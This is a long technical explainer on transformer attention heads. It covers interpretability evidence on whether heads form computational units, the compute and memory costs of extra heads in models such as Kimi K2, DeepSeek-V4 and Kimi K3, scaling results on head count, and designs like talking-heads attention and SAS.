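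But an ablation would give different results in the two cases. With separate jobs, zeroing head 1 removes the number from "office" and leaves the gender unchanged. With mixed jobs, the same ablation changes the message from (0.9, 0.1) to (−0.15, 0.45), so head 1 appears responsible for both features.

Training often includes a small penalty on large weights, which could favour one arrangement over another. Here the penalty has opposing effects, because mixed jobs require longer value updates, which it discourages, but less extreme attention scores, which it favours.

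Mixing functions across heads changes the attention weights and the copied vectors but not the messages between tokens. With or without mixing, the messages from one source token span at most H directions, where H is the number of heads. The number of heads therefore matters even if studying heads individually is a poor way to learn what the layer does.

### Separate factors, shared heads

Nobody knows every function that a layer performs in an ordinary language model, so a head that looks confusing may just be hard to interpret. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) avoids this problem by training transformers on artificial sequences with known structure. Several hidden factors generate each sequence. To predict the next token well, the model has to update its estimate of each factor independently.

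Models trained on such data represent the factors separately in the residual stream. In a related experiment with five linked processes, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that the factors' directions overlapped almost completely before training and became orthogonal (at right angles) during training. One might expect each factor to have its own heads as well.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* found that some heads specialised in one factor, some worked together on a single factor, and some contributed to several factors at once. The outcome depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the process that generated the data.

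The spectrum is a set of numbers that describe how quickly the influence of past tokens fades. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) derives the update that an attention layer needs for a single process of this kind. In the simplest case, the contribution of a token n places back is proportional to λ^n, where λ is one of the numbers in the spectrum.

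If λ is 0.5, the contributions fade with distance as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and one head can match them with its attention weights. If λ is −0.5, the contributions alternate in sign, as 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on. Attention weights can't be negative, so this single function takes two heads with opposite OV maps, one for the even distances and one for the odd. Two factors with the same λ can share a head, because the same attention weights work for both and the OV map can write each factor's update in its own direction.

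*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* introduces "effective subspace attention" to recover the function when single heads look confusing. This measure combines the heads' attention weights with what their OV maps write in one factor's directions. For Maria's number at "office", a similar sum is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.9 when the heads have mixed jobs and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 when they have separate jobs.

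These experiments show that independent functions can share heads even when the model represents them separately, but not how often this happens in models trained on language.

### Weights that span heads

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) looked for units of computation in a small language model without assuming that these units match attention heads. The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads of dimension 128.

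Researchers wrote each of a model's weight matrices as a sum of rank-1 pieces called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. Training adjusted the pieces so that the model would need as few as possible on any given text. Training also aimed to make the unneeded pieces removable in any combination without changing the model's output, and an adversarial search looked for combinations that did change it. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token.

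A piece of the query matrix produces a vector of 768 numbers, 128 for each head, so it can contribute to all six heads' queries. The magnitude of each head's block of 128 shows how much of the piece belongs to that head. In the second layer, which the researchers studied most closely, most query and key pieces had weight in every head, and none belonged to one head alone. The value and output pieces seemed to be spread across heads in a similar way.

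Bushnaq and colleagues call this only weak, indirect evidence of shared computation. Their method does not reward keeping a piece inside one head, and a fitted vector rarely contains a block of exact zeros.

#### One query piece that affects several heads

An ablation provides stronger evidence. One head in the second layer gives about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. But other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed a single query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing other query pieces made almost no visible difference.

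However, these heads seem to copy different content. Their OV maps read from directions that overlapped about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that several heads together can read more of a recent token's vector than one head could. On this interpretation, the heads share the rule for where to attend and divide up the content to copy, which fits the original argument for having many heads.

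The same query piece also works with a key piece that responds to punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries. Together, the two pieces make one head attend to boundaries many tokens back and others attend only to nearby ones, so heads that share a piece aren't necessarily interchangeable.

Another query piece, which detects verbs such as "is" and "seems" after words like "it" and "there", is much more concentrated. Most of its weight is in one head, with a smaller share in a second and very little in the other four.

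The decomposition is approximate. When the model ran with only the pieces marked as needed, its loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how the researchers chose which pieces to mark. The original model had reached that level after about 8 to 12 percent of its training. This account may therefore leave out some of what the attention layers do.

### Addition with two, three or four heads

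The apparent division of labour can also depend on how many heads the designer provides. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer model to add two five-digit numbers. The model worked with two, three or four heads, and they studied the three-head version because its attention patterns separated the tasks most clearly.

The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs to know about carries before it has written the lower digits. To find the thousands digit, the three heads look at neighbouring columns:

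- The third head adds the two thousands digits and ignores any carry.
- The second head checks whether the hundreds digits produce a carry or add up to exactly 9, in which case a carry from the tens would pass through.
- The first head checks whether the tens digits produce a carry.

Quirke and Barez propose that the feed-forward layer then looks up the answer from the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, but they did not test this step.

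Replacing the first or second head's output with its average raised the loss from 0.05 to 0.08 on questions that need only the simple column sums. Replacing the third head's output in the same way raised the loss to 3.7, which is good evidence that the third head does the basic addition in that model.

But addition doesn't require this division. A model with two heads has to fit the same work into fewer heads, and a model with four can spread it further. The result is clean partly because the three-head model was chosen as the easiest to interpret. A researcher who studied only that model might conclude that addition consists of three natural jobs, one per head.

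### Attention superposition

A layer might perform more functions than it has heads, with individual functions spread across several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues use the term "attention head superposition" only for this case, while others use similar terms for almost any function that several heads share.

Small constructed models show that several heads can share one function. *Gated Attention Blocks* describes a layer with two heads and three functions. Each head performs one function alone, and the third appears only when their outputs reinforce or cancel each other. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* argues that training pushes a model to spread a function over several heads when a prediction depends on a nonlinear combination of several source tokens. For example, the difference between two heads can compute XOR even though neither head computes it alone.

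The evidence is less direct in larger models. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer language model. The replacement had 100,000 "features", each carrying one kind of content between tokens using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. They compared it with a version that tied each feature to a single head.

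The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also attended more often between tokens with no apparent connection. Features that can mix heads freely should fit somewhat better anyway, so the better fit alone is weak evidence for superposition. The loss of clear attention patterns is harder to explain that way. Jermyn and colleagues considered the comparison moderate evidence for superposition and presented all their results as preliminary. Features for induction were not widely shared and relied mainly on known induction heads.

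He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced attention layers with thousands of small heads that each write in a single direction. In their analysis, about 25 percent of these small heads matched functions that were spread over several original heads. For example, one small head in Pythia-160M predicts "you" when an earlier phrase containing that word recurs, and two original heads in the same layer contribute almost equally to this function.

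In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) wrote that they suspect attention superposition occurs but have no confirmed example in a real language model. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several heads are considered together. The two heads that share the "you" unit would probably not qualify, because each is recognisable as an induction head on its own.

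#### Several functions inside one head

A head can also have several unrelated jobs without any superposition. Luger and colleagues found a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, links the parts of long words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three jobs.

A neuron can write in only one direction, so if it had three jobs, later layers would need the outputs of other neurons to tell which job was active. A head can write the output of each job in a different direction, which lets later layers separate them without help from other heads. *Beyond Components* (2025) similarly reports that single directions inside one head carry distinct functions.

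Other heads may have only one function. Luger and colleagues studied a head that selects the right option in multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it seemed to do the more general task of finding the content that the model was about to repeat. Their best guess was that both behaviors are the same function, but they were not fully convinced.

### Why some heads still look like useful units

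*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* found that zeroing as few as five heads in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters lowered performance on a target skill, such as maths, by up to 60 percent while largely preserving unrelated skills. If every function were spread evenly across a model, removing a few heads would damage all skills to a similar degree.

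But when the researchers kept the heads for a skill and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly, so other parts of the model were also necessary. The result narrows down which attention heads a skill depends on, but to five heads rather than one.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the sets of model parts that matter for different tasks, two tasks at a time. Feed-forward blocks made up most of the shared parts, while attention heads appeared mainly among the parts specific to one task, at least in the larger sets. Heads therefore distinguish tasks better than whole feed-forward blocks do.

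A single head can also have a strong effect. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow. Some heads responded when the colour matched the object and others when it did not. Scaling the output of one of these heads was enough to reverse the answer, though at normal strength several heads may contribute to it.

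A function can also have some weight in a head without depending on that head. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) examined how heads in GPT-2 small influence heads in later layers. They found that most earlier heads write at least something in the directions that a later head uses for its queries or keys. If any such contribution counted as involvement, nearly every head would be involved in every function.

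Franco and Crovella then split each attention score into 64 parts and kept the largest positive ones, discarding the rest as noise that summed to roughly zero. Usually 20 or fewer parts remained, and often only two or three. Counting only these parts generally left a small set of earlier heads, many of which other researchers had already linked to the task. The same caution applies to the query and key weights that Bushnaq and colleagues measured, unless an ablation shows that those weights matter.

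Ablation can also overstate how widely a function is spread. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from completing a repeated "Aunt" with "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3 and 10 percent of its heads. When they kept the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. Much of the apparent spread therefore came from later heads that compensated for the change.

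### A test that could separate the views

A decisive experiment would remove one function from selected heads without changing their other functions. The query piece behind attention to recent tokens is a good candidate. Bushnaq and colleagues removed it from the whole layer and measured the change in attention. A further test would remove it from one head at a time, then keep it in only one head at a time, and measure next-token predictions in each case. The other heads' attention patterns would have to stay fixed so that they could not compensate.

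If one head performs the function, removing the piece from that head should harm the predictions almost as much as removing it from every head, and keeping it only there should preserve them. If several heads hold spare copies, keeping the piece in any one of them should be enough, but not if each head supplies a different part.

Training the same model from several random starting points would be another test. If only the sum of the heads' updates matters, different runs should often divide a function among the heads differently, while the sum stays nearly the same. If a head is a natural unit for that function, most runs should produce one head that performs it, even if its position in the layer changes.

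## What an extra head costs in compute and memory

Each extra head takes computation and often memory. The amounts depend mainly on the length of the text and on whether heads share keys and values.

### The cost of one generated token

The usual unit of computation is a multiply-add, which is one multiplication followed by one addition. (Papers often count it as two floating-point operations, or FLOPs.) Multiplying a vector of D numbers by a matrix with D rows and d columns takes D × d multiply-adds. Each head has three such projections, for queries, keys and values, and an output projection of the same size. If every head has its own keys and values, a layer with H heads therefore spends

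4DHd

multiply-adds on projections for each token. The new token then attends to L earlier tokens. Each head computes L dot products of length d and adds up L weighted value vectors of length d, so all heads together spend about

2LHd

Attention takes more compute than the projections when L is greater than 2D. The number of heads doesn't affect this threshold, because the compute for each is proportional to Hd.

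With D = 4,096, attention becomes the larger cost after 8,192 tokens. The table gives the costs per layer for each generated token, in millions, starting with 32 heads of dimension 128. The last two columns are for 64 heads, first of dimension 64 and then of dimension 128.

| Cost (millions) | 32 × 128, 4,000 tokens | 32 × 128, 128,000 tokens | 64 × 64, 128,000 tokens | 64 × 128, 128,000 tokens |
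|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection multiply-adds | 67 | 67 | 67 | 134 |
| Attention multiply-adds | 33 | 1,049 | 1,049 | 2,097 |
| Softmax exponentials | 0.13 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Numbers in the KV cache | 33 | 1,049 | 1,049 | 2,097 |

One head of dimension 128 requires about 3.1 million multiply-adds at 4,000 tokens and 35 million at 128,000. A feed-forward layer with an inner width of 4D requires 134 million at any length. Doubling the number of heads while keeping their dimension fixed therefore raises the combined compute of the attention and feed-forward layers by 43 percent at 4,000 tokens and 89 percent at 128,000.

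Splitting a fixed total width into more heads leaves the number of multiply-adds and the size of the cache unchanged, but it requires more exponentials, because the softmax computes one per head for each earlier token. A head of dimension 128 does 256 multiply-adds per exponential, while a head of dimension 16 does 32. GPUs compute exponentials much more slowly than multiply-adds, so very narrow heads can run slower for the same number of multiply-adds. Software that stores every head's full table of scores also needs more memory as the number of heads grows.

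#### Reading the cache

When each head has its own keys and values, the program reads each cached number once per generated token and uses it in one multiply-add. A GPU can do many multiply-adds in the time it takes to read one number from its main memory, so it often spends most of this step waiting for data.

At two bytes per number, the cache in the example takes 2.1 GB per layer at 128,000 tokens, or 67 GB for 32 layers. Each token takes 512 KiB across all 32 layers (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). *Sebastian Raschka’s LLM Architecture Gallery*, an article about an online catalogue of open models, gives the same figure per token for OLMo 2 7B, which has 32 layers and separate keys and values for each head. Llama 3 8B, also with 32 layers, stores only 128 KiB per token because it uses grouped-query attention.

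If H query heads share G KV heads, the cache shrinks and the projections require only 2D(H + G)d multiply-adds, but attention still requires 2LHd. In the example with eight KV heads, going from 32 to 64 query heads doubles the attention computation and raises the projections' multiply-adds from 42 to 75 million, but the cache stays the same size.

### Why Kimi K2 has 64 heads

The Chinese company Moonshot AI weighed the compute and memory that extra heads require when it designed Kimi K2, an open model released in July 2025. It copied most of the design from DeepSeek-V3, including latent attention, the model width of 7,168 and the 61 layers. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which most feed-forward layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few. Moonshot raised the number of experts per layer from 256 to 384 but cut the heads from 128 to 64.

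Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the experiment behind the model's use of 64 heads per layer. Moonshot trained smaller models with as many heads per layer as they had layers, and compared them with versions that had twice as many heads, at compute budgets from 1.2 × 10^20 to 9 × 10^20 FLOPs. With the same number of training tokens, doubling the heads lowered validation loss by 0.5 to 1.2 percent. In the full-size model, going from 64 to 128 heads would have raised inference computation by 83 percent at a sequence length of 128,000 tokens.

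The formulas above give almost the same figure. With 64 heads of dimension 128 in each of 61 layers, attention over 128,000 tokens takes about 128 billion multiply-adds for each new token. The 32.6 billion parameters the model uses per token add roughly one multiply-add each. Doubling the heads adds another 128 billion for attention and about 5 billion for larger projections, which raises the total by 83 percent. At 4,000 tokens, the total would rise by only about 25 percent, and more than half of that would come from the projections.

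Moonshot concluded that the gain did not justify the extra compute, especially since adding experts could improve the model with less compute. In its tests, a model with eight times as many experts as each token uses needed 1.69 times as much training compute to reach a loss of 1.5 as a model with 48 times as many. Kimi K2 uses the 48-to-1 ratio.

The gain from doubling the heads may also come partly from the extra parameters, because the comparison matched training tokens rather than model size. Liu, Peng and colleagues found no such gain when they doubled the query heads but kept the number of parameters constant.

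#### The effect on memory traffic

Shaowei Liu, an infrastructure engineer at Moonshot, explained the choice from the serving side in a post soon after the release. None of the alternative designs Moonshot tried had beaten DeepSeek-V3's, so the team kept that design and changed only its dimensions. The team also required that the new model cost no more to run.

Adding experts increased how much weight data each GPU had to read. When a model generates text for many users at once, its GPUs have to read most of the expert weights at every step. With the experts spread over 128 GPUs, going from 256 to 384 experts raised the weights on each GPU from about 7.5 to 10 GB.

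Halving the heads more than made up for this by cutting the attention projections from 10 billion to 5 billion parameters. Each GPU works with a full copy of these weights, so it reads about 5 GB less per step. Under latent attention, the KV cache stayed the same size.

Fewer heads also left more room for speculative decoding, in which a model checks several guessed tokens in one step. Shaowei Liu warns that all these estimates assume Moonshot's own GPU model, and that other companies should not simply copy the settings.

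### Why DeepSeek chose 128

According to Moonshot's report, DeepSeek-V3 has about twice as many heads as layers to make better use of memory bandwidth, the speed at which a GPU can read its memory. This makes sense for latent attention because all heads read the same 576 stored numbers per token. During generation, each head uses all 576 to compute a score and 512 of them for the weighted average, or 1,088 multiply-adds per earlier token. With 64 heads, the GPU does about 121 multiply-adds for each number it reads, and with 128 heads about 242. As long as reading takes longer than calculating, the GPU can compute the extra heads in time it would otherwise spend waiting for memory.

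The advantage ends once calculation takes longer than reading, and that point depends on the GPU. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on another open model, states that DeepSeek chose its head count to match Nvidia's H800 chip and that this number does not suit other hardware. Extra heads also offer no advantage when a model first processes a long prompt. The model handles many tokens at once, so calculation usually limits its speed, and the amount of calculation in attention grows with the number of heads times the square of the prompt's length. Shaowei Liu writes that DeepSeek's larger number of heads slows both prompt processing and generation.

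The developers of GLM-5 cut the number of heads by a third and widened each from 192 to 256 dimensions. This kept the number of parameters and the training computation constant but reduced the computation needed to generate each token. Under latent attention, each head works directly on the compressed vector during generation and needs 1,088 multiply-adds per earlier token regardless of its width, so the total depends on the number of heads. With an adjusted training method, the model with fewer, wider heads performed as well as the original design.

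Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*, propose a design that avoids tying a model to one type of GPU by letting the same weights run in two ways. One reads the small compressed vector and does more calculation. The other expands that vector into keys and values for groups of heads, so it reads more but calculates less. The better choice depends on the GPU's ratio of computing speed to memory speed and on how many GPUs share the work. With eight query heads per group, the final training losses were close to those of ordinary latent attention.

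### A law relating loss to head count

Moonshot tested only one doubling of the head count, but Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured loss over a wide range of head counts in *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling*. They trained models with the same general design as Llama 3, all with heads of dimension 64. Unlike most designers, they did not require H × d to equal the model width, so they could add or remove heads without changing the rest of the model.

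The loss followed a simple curve. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on passages of about 1,000 tokens, they fitted

loss = 0.301 × H^−0.227 + 2.622

The table applies this formula to several head counts.

| Heads | Predicted loss | Reduction from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.810 | – |
| 16 | 2.782 | 1.0% |
| 32 | 2.759 | 0.8% |
| 64 | 2.739 | 0.7% |
| 128 | 2.722 | 0.6% |

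Each doubling lowers the loss by a little less than the one before. Although the models are much smaller than Kimi K2, the predicted gains fall within the 0.5 to 1.2 percent that Moonshot measured. As in Moonshot's test, every extra head added parameters. Adding query heads lowered the loss more than adding the same number of KV heads, even though the increase in parameters is the same.

The curve is reliable only near the head counts that Chen and colleagues tested. Their curves for different model sizes cross at about 8,000 heads, beyond which the smaller model would have the lower loss, a result they consider wrong. For their 470-million-parameter model, they also fitted a second curve with a loss floor of 1.53 instead of 2.473. The two curves give almost the same loss at 32 heads (2.852 and 2.850), and both fit the data very well. The results therefore clearly show diminishing returns,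 but not how low the loss could go with an unlimited number of heads.

#### Recommended head counts by text length

Making the whole model larger can also lower the loss. The memory and computation this adds per token don't depend on the length of the text, while those needed for attention grow with it. Chen and colleagues therefore searched for the combination of model size, query heads and KV heads that would reach a given loss with the least memory and computation. They fitted a curve of loss against model size for each of 21 head configurations, then calculated the memory and computation each would need. The table lists their recommended numbers of query heads and KV heads, in that order.

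| Target loss | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 32, 1 | 16, 1 | 8, 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| 2.6 | 32, 8 | 16, 4 | 16, 2 | 16, 2 | 8, 1 |
| 2.4 | 32, 32 | 32, 32 | 32, 8 | 32, 8 | 32, 4 |

For comparison, models with Llama 3's head configuration reach a loss of about 2.62 with 1 billion parameters and 2.45 with 3 billion. As the text gets longer, using few heads and a larger model becomes more efficient. A lower target loss requires a larger model, so attention takes a smaller share of the total compute and memory, and more heads become worthwhile. The search included at most 32 heads, so the best number for a loss of 2.4 could be higher.

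At 128,000 tokens, a 1.8-billion-parameter model with eight query heads and one KV head would reach the same loss as a 1.2-billion-parameter model with Llama 3's configuration, using 51 percent less memory and 58 percent less computation. Chen and colleagues trained one model of each kind to check this. The larger model, which had fewer heads, generated about 60 percent more tokens per second and scored almost the same on common-sense questions (45.5 percent against 45.7 percent).

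It also did better at finding a hidden fact, scoring 96.9 percent against 90.9 in texts of up to 8,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the scores fell to 6.7 and 5.2 percent. Both models practically failed, so we can't tell from this test whether eight heads are enough at the length for which Chen and colleagues recommend them.

The recommendations also depend on the relative weights of memory and computation, which the researchers based on tests of their own hardware. Every head had 64 dimensions, so the search did not include replacing many narrow heads with a few wide ones, the change that helped retrieval most in the experiments by Tokui and colleagues.

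### Head counts in late 2026

The number of heads still varies among newer models. Moonshot kept 64 heads in Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7-Code, released between January and June 2026, according to settings listed by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It then moved to 96 in Kimi K3. The table's figures for the three smaller models come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

| Model | Query heads per layer | Keys and values | Layers with softmax attention over the whole text |
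|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 to K2.7-Code | 64 | Latent | 61 of 61 |
| Kimi K3 | 96 | Latent | 24 of 93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 128 | One KV head | None, except in compressed form |
| A 33-billion-parameter coding model | 56 | 8 KV heads | 52 of 52 |
| Domyn Edge | 32 | 8 KV heads | 12 of 36 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 24 | 8 KV heads | One in six |

Almost no recent model stores separate keys and values for every head. Of the 101 open models Raschka counted in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 65 use grouped-query attention or a close variant, 24 use latent attention, and only three use ordinary multi-head attention (GPT-2 XL and two OLMo models).

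Domyn Edge varies the width of its heads instead of their number. Its local layers, which attend to the last 1,024 tokens, have heads of dimension 64, while its global layers have heads of dimension 256. Only the heads that have to search the whole text are wider, much as Tokui and colleagues widened only the full-attention heads.

#### Compressed text and 128 wide heads

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 128 query heads of dimension 512, according to SemiAnalysis. Together they are about nine times as wide as the model's 7,168-dimensional token vectors. At this width, attention from one token to 128,000 separate tokens would take about 17 billion multiply-adds per layer.

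*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the model avoids this by merging the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into compressed entries, which all query heads share. Some layers make one entry for every four tokens and read only the 1,024 most relevant. Others make one for every 128 tokens and read them all, which is 1,000 entries at this length. All of these layers also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. Each head therefore reads only about 1,100 entries, and attention takes around 150 million multiply-adds per layer, plus the compute needed to select the entries.

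At this point the projections become the larger problem. The heads output 128 × 512 = 65,536 numbers, and mapping them to 7,168 with one matrix would take 470 million multiply-adds per token, about three times as many as attention itself. *DeepSeek V4*, an independent guide to the model, explains that the model divides the heads into 16 groups and maps each group's output to a shorter vector before the final projection. If each shorter vector has 1,024 numbers, as the model's settings suggest, the total falls to about 184 million multiply-adds.

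*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later, smaller model that saves further memory by sharing one set of stored keys and values across several layers. Raschka lists the model's cache as growing by only 3.125 KiB per token, counting all layers.

#### How linear attention changes the cost in Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. The model has 96 heads in each of its 93 layers, 50% more per layer than Kimi K2, and accepts texts of up to a million tokens. But only 24 of the layers use latent attention over the whole text, with gated outputs, while the other 69 use linear attention.

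A linear head keeps no list of earlier keys and values. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of software for running such models, explains that each head instead stores a single matrix of 128 × 128 numbers. For each new token, the head weakens the matrix's old contents, looks up what it already holds for the token's key, corrects this towards the new value and then reads the result with the query. These four steps take roughly

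4d² = 4 × 128 × 128 ≈ 66,000

multiply-adds, however long the text is. A softmax head of the same dimension needs as many once it attends to 256 tokens, and about 500 times as many at 128,000. A linear head still has to compute its projections, which take about 3.7 million multiply-adds at K3's width, so nearly all of its cost is now fixed.

K3's larger head count is less of a departure from Moonshot's earlier decision than it seems, because K3 has fewer heads that read the whole text. It has 24 × 96 = 2,304 of them, while Kimi K2 has 61 × 64 = 3,904. By the earlier formula, doubling the heads would raise computation at 128,000 tokens by about 42 percent in K3 and 80 percent in Kimi K2 through attention alone.

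Memory use falls too. SGLang puts the cache of the 24 latent layers at 27 KB per token on each GPU, compared with 105 KB if all 93 layers used latent attention. For a million tokens, that is about 27 GB instead of 105 GB. The matrices of the linear layers take a fixed 54 MB per request on each of eight GPUs, as much as the cache for about 2,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* cites Moonshot's report that linear attention makes generation up to 6.3 times faster at a million tokens.

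Linear heads lose accuracy as the text grows, because the contents of their fixed-size matrix increasingly mix. SGLang gives the example of a text that says a man lives in Beijing and later that he has moved to Shanghai. The simplest form of linear attention would return a blend of the two cities. K3's version can overwrite the old entry, but entries for unrelated keys still interfere. K3's 24 latent layers preserve access to individual tokens.

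With linear attention, the number of heads also affects memory, even when H × d is fixed. The matrices hold H × d² numbers per layer, so halving the number of heads doubles their total size. *MS-GLA* (2026) uses four heads in a small model of a related type, a choice based on earlier tests in which more heads worsened perplexity, while fewer heads improved it only slightly and used much more memory.

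#### Sparse selection in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In November 2026 Moonshot also limited how many earlier tokens the heads in the remaining 24 layers attend to. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that in Kimi K3.1 Pro a small learned component called the indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one, and the heads attend only to those.

At 2d multiply-adds per head and token, as before, the cost of attention with 96 heads at 128,000 tokens falls from about 3.1 billion multiply-adds per layer to 50 million. The indexer still has to score the whole text, which takes about 520 million multiply-adds with its 32 heads of dimension 128. The total is between five and six times lower than in K3. According to Raschka's gallery, the cache grows from 27 to 33 KiB per token.

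In such a layer, the compute needed to find tokens no longer depends on the number of ordinary heads. At any length beyond 2,048 tokens, an extra head of dimension 128 adds about 0.5 million multiply-adds for attention, compared with 33 million for a head that reads 128,000 tokens in full. Its projections add several million, so they now take more compute than its attention.

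## Designs that get more distinct updates from the same compute

Even where attention now takes little compute, an ordinary extra head still needs its own queries, attention weights and slice of the output matrix. Several designs separate these parts to get more varied updates from the heads a layer already has. In an ordinary layer, one token can send at most one direction per head, and not all of these designs raise that limit.

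### Mixing scores and weights across heads

Shazeer, Lan and colleagues (2020), in *Talking-Heads Attention*, added two small learned matrices, P and R, to the attention layer. P mixes the heads' scores before the softmax, and R mixes their attention weights after it:

s_ij^h = Σ_c P_ch (q_i^c · k_j^c)

b_ij^e = Σ_h R_he a_ij^h

The weights a_ij^h are the softmax of the mixed scores, and the message from token j to token i is the sum of b_ij^e u_j^e over the value heads e. The layer can now have different numbers of key heads, softmax heads and value heads. A 6-24-6 layer, for example, computes six sets of queries and keys, 24 softmaxes and six sets of values.

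If we stack the messages from token j as before, they factor into

M_j = A_j R U_j

A_j has one column per softmax head and U_j has one row per value head, so the rank is at most the smaller of these two numbers. A 6-24-6 layer therefore can't send updates in more directions than a 6-6-6 layer can. But the entries of R can be negative, so a reader can receive the opposite of a value vector, which an ordinary head can't send. Each softmax head also uses the queries and keys of all the key heads, so narrow heads no longer have to select tokens using only their own queries and keys.

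Shazeer and colleagues tested the design in T5-base, an encoder-decoder model of width 768 trained to fill in missing stretches of text. The table gives the loss (log-perplexity) after a short training run and after one eight times as long. H × d is 768 for both keys and values in every row.

| Key-softmax-value heads | Most directions per source token | Loss, short run | Loss, long run | Seconds per step |
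|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-6-6 | 6 | 1.965 | 1.659 | 0.16 |
| 6-24-6 | 6 | 1.941 | 1.641 | 0.18 |
| 24-6-24 | 6 | 1.959 | 1.667 | 0.20 |
| 6-24-24 | 24 | 1.939 | 1.633 | 0.20 |
| 24-24-6 | 6 | 1.931 | 1.628 | 0.21 |
| 24-24-24 | 24 | 1.910 | 1.624 | 0.22 |

Increasing the number of softmax heads from 6 to 24 lowered the short-run loss from 1.965 to 1.941, although the number of possible directions stayed at six. Going from 6-24-6 to 6-24-24 raised the number of directions to 24 but lowered the loss by only 0.002 in the short run and 0.008 in the long one. Repeated short runs varied by about 0.01, so these results are weak evidence that extra directions help and better evidence that extra attention patterns do.

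Talking heads also helped when heads were very narrow. With ordinary attention, going from 24 heads of dimension 32 to 48 of dimension 16 raised the long-run loss from 1.669 to 1.682. With talking heads, the same change lowered it from 1.624 to 1.603. This supports the view that the harm comes from narrow keys rather than from having many heads.

The two talking-heads matrices have few parameters, but the layer applies them to every pair of tokens. With 24 heads of each kind, this adds 24 × 48 = 1,152 multiplications per pair to the usual 1,536. An ordinary layer with 24 heads of dimension 64 has twice the attention parameters of the talking-heads layer, but it took the same 0.22 seconds per step and reached almost the same long-run loss, 1.625.

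Later designs try to make the mixing more powerful or do it with less compute. *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025) mixes the heads' features instead of their tables of scores, which avoids extra computation for every pair of tokens. In *Interleaved Head Attention*, Duvvuri, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) give each head several mixtures of all the heads' queries, keys and values. With P mixtures, one head can have up to P² attention patterns. They report gains of 10 to 20 percent on a RULER task in which the model must find one fact hidden among similar distractors in texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. But models don't always learn to use the added freedom. *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026) found that with small learning rates, even an enhanced talking-heads layer ends up behaving like ordinary multi-head attention.

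### Simulating 36 heads with 12

SAS (Simulated Attention Score), the design that Zheng and colleagues built after their sweep of head counts, adds heads without making them narrower. In the 125-million-parameter model, each layer first computes 12 queries of dimension 64 as usual. A small network then expands them to 36. In its simplest form it takes the 12 numbers at one position in the queries, one from each head, as a row q and computes

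y = q W_1

q̂ = y + max(0, y) W_2

W_1 is a 12 × 36 matrix, and W_2 is 36 × 36. The layer expands its keys and values in the same way. A similar step lengthens each query and key from 64 to 96 numbers but leaves each value at 64.

An output matrix for 36 heads would be three times as large as one for 12, so SAS divides the heads into three groups of 12, applies the same output matrix to each group and averages the results. Three heads therefore share each slice of the output matrix but have different values, the reverse of multi-query attention. One token can send updates in up to 36 directions instead of 12.

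On Books3, a collection of books, SAS lowered perplexity at every model size:

| Parameters | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, SAS | Milliseconds per step, ordinary | Milliseconds per step, SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 29.80 | 28.37 | 107 | 206 |
| 350 million | 26.05 | 24.91 | 216 | 419 |
| 2.7 billion | 22.18 | 21.62 | 544 | 737 |

The improvement shrinks from 4.8 percent in the smallest model to 2.5 percent in the largest. In a separate test, a 1.5-billion-parameter SAS model trained on 50 billion tokens averaged 55.85 percent on nine benchmarks, against 54.49 percent for a model with ordinary attention.

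In the smallest model, on passages of 1,024 tokens, nearly half of the improvement from SAS came from processing the same number of heads differently, and the rest came from extra heads. Perplexity was 23.67 with ordinary attention, 22.96 with SAS and 12 heads, and 22.14 with SAS and 36 heads.

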